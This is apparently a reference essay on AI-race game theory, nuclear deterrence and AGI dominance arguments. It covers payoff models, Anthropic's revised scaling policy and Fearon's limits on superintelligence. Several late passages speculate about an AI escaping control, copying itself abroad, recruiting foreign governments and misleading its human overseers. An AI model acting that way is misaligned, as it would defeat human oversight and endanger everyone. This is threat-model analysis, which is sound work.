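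Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with a table of payoffs in which each state gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but the printed table reverses these, at least if the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual. As printed, a state would do best to pause whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma. With the error corrected, let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so pausing is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Payoffs like these are why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

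In another of their examples, the United States would need much more confidence in Chinese restraint. Suppose it is about to finish a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. To change its mind, verification would have to make American leaders more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might gamble with human survival. But it also means that the required confidence could be anywhere from 11% to 90%, depending on numbers that nobody knows.

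Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. This is a gap in the argument, because which game the two states are playing depends on the probability of that outcome as well as on how bad it would be.

### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Two equally matched states each choose whether to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. *C* therefore measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, in units of what the winner gains. If both states pause, each gets 0.5. If one races alone, it wins unless a catastrophe strikes, which has a probability of 15%. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and each is equally likely to win if they avoid it. The average payoffs are:

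- Racing alone: 0.85 − 0.15*C*
- Pausing while the rival races: −0.15*C*
- Racing when both race: 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25*C* = 0.375 − 0.25*C*

Suppose that the rival pauses. Racing is better than pausing if

0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5, which means *C* < 0.35 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.33

Now suppose that the rival races. Racing is better if

0.375 − 0.25*C* > −0.15*C*, which means *C* < 0.375 ÷ 0.10 = 3.75

Below 2.33, racing dominates, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma because both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Between 2.33 and 3.75, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so they are in a trust dilemma. Above 3.75, pausing dominates, so each state would pause even if its rival raced.

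| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race alone | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pause alone | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing dominates |

Even within the trust dilemma, the amount of trust required varies with *C*. At *C* = 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to pause, but at *C* = 2.5 the threshold rises to 83%.

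The thresholds also depend on the probabilities. If racing alone carried a 5% risk, a state would race against a paused rival unless *C* exceeded 9, and at a 1% risk, unless *C* exceeded 49. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still choose differently because their scientists disagreed about the odds.

The value of a mutual pause matters just as much. The figure of 0.5 rests on the assumption that a pause delays the race, after which each state has an even chance of winning safely. Katzke and Futerman describe states as defensive, meaning that they want to survive but not to expand. Such a state might value a lasting pause almost as much as a win. If it valued the pause at 0.85 or more, it would not gain by racing against a paused rival, however small *C* was. A government that wanted supremacy might value the pause at only 0.3, which would raise the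 first threshold to 3.67 and almost eliminate the trust dilemma. So the disagreement about which game describes the race is partly a disagreement about what governments want, which realist scholars have debated for decades without reference to AI.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, work out a fuller model on similar lines, in a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, choose between racing and pausing, and four variables determine what each should do:

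- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against a safe win worth 1. It falls on both states.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The higher it is, the less a given lead helps.

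In the model, a state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses runs none. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, though median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess at the total danger, but the model should use only the part that a pause would remove, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all of it. They also assume that the pause is temporary and that one of the states eventually wins safely.

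Each state has two thresholds. Let *L* be the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15 ÷ *σ* be the boost that a racer gets. A state will pause alongside a paused rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

For two equal states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. They call the world between the two thresholds Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both states pause because racing offers too little to justify the danger.

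In the fourth world, Subversion, one state is clearly ahead and pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a racer gains by neglecting safety. It would then win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice, so it has little to gain from taking risks, and it will pause even against a racing laggard once *C* passes about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because neglecting safety is its only real chance of winning.

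This complicates the idea, from the atomic energy case, that rough equality makes agreement easier. With these numbers, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but they need to trust each other unless *C* is at least 8.9. With a clear leader, a mutual pause is impossible when *C* is below 3.6, but above that both sides pause even without trust.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty has a larger effect, with a *σ* of 0.2 lowering them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Each state has less reason to risk a sprint when neither can be confident that sprinting would win.

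### How much danger does a second racer add?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon use a simpler model. The first state to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either hurries. If only one state hurries, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. A state that hurries alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2.4. If *c* is above 2.4, it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call by the broader name "coordination game".

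Pausing never dominates in this model, however large *c* becomes, because one hurried project is enough to impose the whole cost on both states. A state whose rival is already hurrying adds no danger by hurrying too, and it improves its chance of winning. In the worked example above, by contrast, the second racer raises the danger from 15% to 25%, and that increase is the only reason a state would pause while its rival races. If the second racer raised the danger only to 20%, the upper threshold would move from 3.75 to 8. If it added nothing, there would be no upper threshold. The case for stopping unilaterally therefore depends heavily on whether one fewer racer makes the world noticeably safer, an empirical question on which neither RAND nor the Leuven group has evidence. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than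 one.

They also let the game run over many rounds, each with a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI. In such a round both states simply collect the ordinary returns on their AI investments. If each state fixes its policy at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

is smaller than the extra return that steady development brings in the meantime, compared with hurrying alone. With the numbers above and *c* = 1, the part in square brackets is 1.4. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the steady path has to pay only 0.07 more per round. If the chance is 50%, it has to pay 1.4 more. Even 0.07 is doubtful in a market where customers pay for the best model, since the company that hurries will often have it.

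States that can react to each other's past conduct can also each threaten to hurry permanently after a single betrayal. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can work as long as both states are better off in the meantime when both hold back than when both hurry, which is a more plausible condition. But the threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a state that expects to win in the current round has no reason to fear punishment in the next.

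Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. In his analysis, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI and the possibility of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. He thus agrees with Abraham and colleagues and with Roussel and colleagues that states have a selfish reason to cooperate only when the shared danger is large compared with the prize.

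### The original model

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

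If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each gives up safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added risk. With *n* teams this happens at

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls by half, the chance drops to zero.

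Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals can see exactly how capable each of them is, because the state in the lead will cut safety to stay ahead when it sees its rival close behind. This complicates the remedy for the trust dilemma, which is to let each side see what the other is doing. That remedy requires each side to know whether its rival is still racing, not how far it has got, but an inspector who confirms that a project has stopped may well learn how advanced it was.

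Armstrong and colleagues gave disaster a value of 0 and capped enmity at 1, so nobody in their model would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Full enmity corresponds to *C* = 0 in the worked example, where losing is as bad as catastrophe and racing is always the better choice. Some officials may talk about China this way, but few of them can believe it literally, since a country can recover from losing a contest but not from extinction.

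### What the players leave out

All of these models treat a country or a team as one player with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of AI companies, which overstates their control. A country that lets its companies sell advanced chips to its rival, as the United States has done, doesn't look much like a single player in a race. Roussel and colleagues describe the problem as one of nested games. American presidents and their parties are also competing to keep power in elections every four years, and a policy that is rational for the country over decades may not help them win the next election.

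Suppose the true *C* in the worked example is 10, high enough that pausing easily dominates. A president who expects most of the danger to arrive after leaving office might count only a fifth of it, while still hoping for full credit for a win. That president would act as if *C* were 2, which makes racing the dominant choice.

Leaders also act on the cost they perceive, and nobody can measure the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and polls from the same year in which 43% of respondents worried about extinction from AI and 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the national safety institutes that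 followed. This shows that officials started paying attention, but it is weak evidence that they now rate the danger high enough to give up a lead, since a country gives up far less by setting up an institute to test AI models than by accepting a moratorium. Most of the evidence is also from 2023 and 2024. By contrast, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had yet to gain much traction in the federal government.

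The two governments may also disagree about *C*. Suppose one puts it at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race and the second will pause, whatever the other does. A campaign that convinced only the second government would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15%, but it would also let the government that took the danger less seriously win the race. Most of the polls and policies that Roussel and colleagues cite come from the United States and Britain, so they provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk.

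A trust dilemma also becomes harder to resolve as more parties join, because one defector can spoil a pause. If a state has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only 59%. Roussel and colleagues defend their choice of two players by noting that few countries have the required computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Several companies in each country are also racing, and they answer to shareholders.

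Other simplifications could shift the result in either direction. Abraham and colleagues point out that a state might do better by coming second and copying the winner, or that small accidents caused by haste might turn the public against AI and slow the racer down. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might carry on after the race and build a dangerous system of its own. Their model also leaves out the option of continuing development but spending more on safety. Most governments would probably prefer that to either racing or stopping, though they might change their minds once they had to commit to a specific amount.

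### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A policy change at Anthropic is a real example of restraint that depends on rivals. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards required at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

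Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, but promises to keep to them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July 2026 revision still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

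In a post about the change, Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. Meeting one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, and would probably require help from the national security community.

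Anthropic's stated preferences have changed from those of a player for whom pausing is best whatever others do to those of a player in a trust dilemma. It says it would keep to the stricter measures if others did, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer not to. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same, because the promise doesn't bind it as long as others keep racing.

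Anthropic's justification also depends on how adding or removing one racer changes the danger. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. If that is right, pausing alone doesn't reduce the risk, and no value of *C* would justify it. The argument could be right, but it is also what a company with a commercial interest in continuing would like to believe, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

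The condition is also hard to apply, because Anthropic would have to judge whether it could be confident in its competitors, and it can see only part of their internal safeguards. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough.

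## Whether the first state with AGI could dominate the others

Every model of an AI race must assume some value for winning, and the writers who most want their own country to win put it close to everything. The best-known version of their claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination. In his account, this depends mainly on how quickly AI improves. Rivals in earlier technological races tended to be a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would finish before the second one began, but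 if this took decades, several projects would go through the transition at the same time. Bostrom thought that a transition of months or a few years could end either way.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a large technological lead could do, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which he put the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three calendar years would equal the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the two sides in the Gulf War. A lead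 of one year, which Aschenbrenner also thought might be enough, would equal only about ten. He added that in a very fast intelligence explosion, even a few months' lead might be decisive, because superhuman hacking could completely shut down an older military.

Many AI researchers share the assumption about speed. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of respondents to the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. However, that forecast is about invention, and new weapons must still be built before an army can use them.

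Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thought that a couple of years' lead would overcome those as well. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, stealthy mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He granted that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

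Much policy rests on some version of this claim. Aschenbrenner used it to dismiss a safety treaty as "fanciful", since each side would fear that the other was about to break out and win. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the AGI race. Some of this talk probably means only that American companies should sell more AI than Chinese ones. Market share would hardly justify a risk of nuclear war or extinction, so the case for accepting such risks needs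 a prize on the scale that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe.

### What made nuclear weapons revolutionary

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks many who make such comparisons misunderstand what the bomb changed. He makes this argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument covers all of them.

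Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, rather than because of the size of the explosion. Before 1945, a small country that faced a determined great power was nearly helpless unless another great power protected it. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop building its own.

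In Fearon's comparison, conflicts between nuclear powers have become less like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and more like auctions, where a weak bidder who badly wants the item can outbid a strong one. Governments bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would presumably accept a higher risk to stay in power than any foreign government would to remove him. War between nuclear powers remains possible, and both sides could accept a very high risk of it over Taiwan, because both care a great deal about the outcome.

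If this is right, most of the advantages people expect from AGI, such as an economy ten times larger or excellent drones, would not let one nuclear power conquer another. Fearon thinks a state could do that only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

### Why a second strike is hard to escape

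To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines at sea, mobile launchers, hidden or airborne bombers and buried stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody can rehearse such an attack against a real opponent. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could help a leader reliably estimate the odds of success. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still have to launch missiles or overthrow the government.

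The rival would also respond. American work on missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where the enemy forces hunting them couldn't follow. The rival could also use decoys, which are cheap. A desperate state could even hide small nuclear bombs inside its enemy's territory beforehand, and Fearon points out that Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

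Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A missile shield that stopped each weapon with the same reliability would do no better by itself. But an attacker with both would let each weapon through only one time in 10,000, and then

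0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Fearon discusses the first strike and the shield separately, but Aschenbrenner expects the winner to have both, which would be far more dangerous than either alone. Fearon still has good replies. A smuggled bomb gets around the shield, and a single software fault could make many interceptors miss at once. Most importantly, the 99% figure would come from simulations that nobody could check. A leader who wrongly trusted it might lose several cities.

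### AGI Calvinball

Debates about these possibilities easily turn into what Fearon calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. An imaginary opponent suggests that AGI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, and Fearon answers that the country can air-gap the system, or disconnect it from outside networks. The opponent then suggests that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers inside, or the country's leaders. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. The opponent next proposes perfect missile defence, and Fearon replies that bombs could be smuggled in. He replies only "That would really be something" when the opponent says that AGI would detect every smuggler.

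One critic objects that a threat with no limits can't guide policy. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence against it would work, and the only rational course would be to destroy work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would also make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

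Aschenbrenner's argument requires a superintelligence that can find every submarine and will still obey the officials who own it. If the system has ordinary limits, nuclear deterrence probably survives and the winner gains much less than he expects. If it has almost no limits, the winning government may not be able to control it, and citizens may not be able to control the government. Aschenbrenner says that a decisive advantage requires nothing "godlike", so he believes a system between these extremes would be enough. But Katzke and Futerman's objection applies to that system too, because progress fast enough to make a lead decisive leaves little time to learn how to control it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes the same objection.

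Fearon then tries to put some bounds on what AGI could do. A few come from physics, such as the speed of light, and another comes from randomness. Suppose a general chooses between routes of attack by flipping a coin in private. The enemy's AI would need precise measurements of the coin to predict the result, and it doesn't have them, so it can't predict the route before the order goes out.

Missing information is a more general limit. Fearon doubts that AGI will be able to tell whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, since the answer depends on too many small events that nobody observes. AGI could give a probability, but nobody could tell whether it was accurate, because there have been no comparable wars to test it on. A first strike is hard to assess for the same reason. It happens only once, so planners can't learn from its faults the way engineers do with an air traffic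 system, which also has a huge number of parts that can fail but runs every day.

The last limit is collective choice. Even a brilliant design for drone swarms requires factories, and then thousands of decisions by people who want different things and keep some of what they know to themselves. Fearon cites two theorems here. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual preferences into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that no reasonable voting system can guarantee that everyone will vote honestly. Both theorems would still hold in a world with AGI. However, they rule out only perfect procedures, and no country has ever needed a perfect procedure to build a weapon, including the United States when it built the atomic bomb. If robots did most of the work, as Aschenbrenner expects, fewer people would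 have to agree.

### Hidden forces

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger version of the point about information in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To locate hidden weapons, a military has to combine reports from satellites, radar and sonar and decide which refer to the same object, a task called sensor fusion. If three sensors each report the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. With 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. A defender can increase the number further by adding decoys.

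Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that some of these problems would be too hard for any computer. Fearon, who generally agrees with him, describes this as certain in one place and as possible in another. The weaker version is easier to defend. Proofs of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and finding a good approximate answer often takes much less computation. An attacker could also avoid part of the problem by collecting better data, for instance by following a submarine from the moment it leaves port. But an approximate answer that missed one submarine would leave the attacker open to retaliation, so Geist's argument is more persuasive about a disarming strike than about most other military tasks.

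Fearon says that his argument doesn't depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. It does depend on how long a rival has between noticing a threat and facing it, since new torpedoes and submarine bases take years to build. With a few months' warning, a government could put more submarines to sea and keep bombers in the air, but it couldn't redesign its forces. The attacker would face delays too, because it would have to manufacture weapons such as mouse-sized drones. Fearon's case is therefore strong if the lead builds up visibly over years. It is weaker if the lead is sudden, but still plausible, because submarines are hard to find even for an attacker that takes its rival by surprise.

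### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A state that reached AGI first and kept its lead for two years would still have to turn that lead into power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained lasting economic leadership more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere.

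Ding compares three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain led the first because its mechanics used iron machinery in many trades, and that cotton exports were less important than people usually think. In the second, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did, partly because American firms adopted computers more widely. Ding says the winner each time was better at training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

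By this reasoning, the United States could have the best AI laboratories and still fall behind a country better at using AI in ports, hospitals and arms factories. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, suggests China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and count on using the technology better. Fearon thinks AGI may have its greatest military effects in whichever country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on the country's society and government than on its AI.

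Theft also makes a long monopoly less likely. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could easily steal the key algorithms unless American companies greatly improved their security. His plan depended on an alliance of democracies holding a lead and using it together. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

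Ding's history is a limited guide to AGI because the technologies he studied needed people to install them, while a system that could redesign a factory by itself might spread much faster than electricity did. His theory also concerns economic leadership over decades. It gives reason to doubt that the first state to build AGI would leave everyone else behind, but no reason to doubt that AI will shift power between countries, perhaps by a great deal.

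### What nuclear deterrence does not protect

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest can't launch a second strike, so Fearon's argument applies to them only to the extent that a nuclear ally would risk its own cities to defend them. The ally would have to be willing to risk more than the attacker, which might care more about the outcome. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or places that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. He mentions Azerbaijan's early use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and worries that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders on the whole once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground. But AI that cleared its owner's networks of intruders while disabling the enemy's could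 greatly help an attacker, at least for a while.

A state could also dominate others without conquering them. North Korea is safe from invasion, but no great power would want to be in its position. A government that expected a rival to control the world's most productive economy could agree with everything Fearon says about missiles and still want to race. But it would be racing for wealth and influence, and a country that falls behind in those can try to catch up.

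Fearon expects the worst effects of AGI to come from individuals and small groups. If AGI enabled anyone to design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States worry him less because they can deter each other, and because a government that releases a disease has to protect its own population from it. The threat of retaliation against cities would not deter a terrorist who has none to protect and wants to die. Fearon also expects AI to help small groups run campaigns that destroy trust, which would make it harder for governments to deal with other problems, including AI.

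Fearon is sceptical about dominance, but these fears bring him closer to the catastrophic-risk argument. The United States and China might both want to keep AI-designed pathogens out of private hands, just as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. He thinks cooperation would be much harder this time, because wide access to the underlying science probably brings enormous benefits and inspectors would struggle to distinguish forbidden work from medical research.

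### Losing control without anybody winning

If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, an all-out race for AGI and preventive attacks on a rival's AI projects both lose most of their justification. The winner of a race would gain much less than its advocates say, and a government has little reason to risk nuclear war to stop an advantage that its own submarines would cancel. Both conclusions assume that governments believe him. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, and Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if no such strike could work.

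War is the second part of the "triple risk" that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see in a race to superintelligence. The first is losing, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. Besides the fear of a first strike, they think a race could lead to war by pushing governments to automate military decisions. They cite the "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and suggest that weaker states losing ground might find the idea attractive. Because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, two states could also disagree about who is ahead and go to war with both expecting to win. It isn't clear that China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and finds that "US-associated actors" created and promoted nearly all of it. They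 worry that China will start racing if Americans keep saying that it already has.

The third danger is loss of control. Fearon says he has no considered views on AI that acts on its own and threatens global security, which is one of five national security problems he takes from a list by the RAND analysts Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. He thinks the two problems that concern wonder weapons and the balance of power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or attacks. He wants more attention to weapons in the hands of non-experts and, to some extent, to instability.

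Rendall and colleagues suspect Fearon of using his question about how to define superintelligence to discount the threat. They reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They are right that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being unlikely. But Fearon was mostly asking how to plan for a threat with no known limits, and the example of viruses does little to answer that, because people planned against biological weapons once they knew roughly what viruses could do.

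A race to build AGI can be dangerous even if nobody can win it. Governments that wrongly believe in a decisive advantage will still cut corners on safety, and the system they build might escape their control whether or not it could have disarmed a rival such as China. Nuclear deterrence gives weaker protection against an escaped system than against a government, because it works by threatening something the other side wants to keep, such as its cities. An AI system that had copied itself onto computers in many countries would have no population to protect, though threats to the power stations and data centres it runs on might deter it.

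Some of Fearon's limits would apply to such a system as well. It couldn't predict the coin flip either, and it would need factories before it had an army. But he drew these limits to show that one state cannot reliably disarm another from outside. A system that a government had already installed in its own ministries and arms factories would start on the inside, where an air gap would give little protection. It might also get help from other states. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who in 2016 imagined an AI sending copies of its code to weak foreign governments and promising to help them achieve world domination. This remains speculation, but it would require only persuasion. The "highly effective" mind control that Fearon dismisses as fanciful is an extreme form of persuasion, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which suggests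 that milder forms are already arriving.

Daniel Deudney approaches the problem as one of restraining power. Inoguchi (2008), a review of his book *Bounding Power*, presents it as part of a revival of classical political theory. Its central idea is that people are unsafe both when nobody holds power over the quarrelling parties and when one party holds all of it. Republics try to avoid both dangers by making power holders check one another. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply this tradition to superintelligence, which they say would have powers that people used to ascribe to gods. Rendall and colleagues write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

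On this view, neither China, an American president nor a machine should have overwhelming power without checks, so it matters less which of them holds it. Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expects that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitution would hold. Fearon also doubts that people should trust their own government with godlike powers. But constitutional checks depend on judges, legislators and journalists who understand roughly as much as the president they are watching. With a superintelligence, they would be watching a system that understood far more than they did and might have good reason to mislead them.

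## Deterring a superintelligence project by the threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first can try to overtake it, bargain with it or sabotage its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could deter anyone from trying to build superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They accept much of the catastrophic-risk argument, including the danger of losing control of AI, but their plan relies on each government's wish to protect itself rather than on concern for humanity.

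### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without bringing about its own ruin. Their reasoning has four steps:

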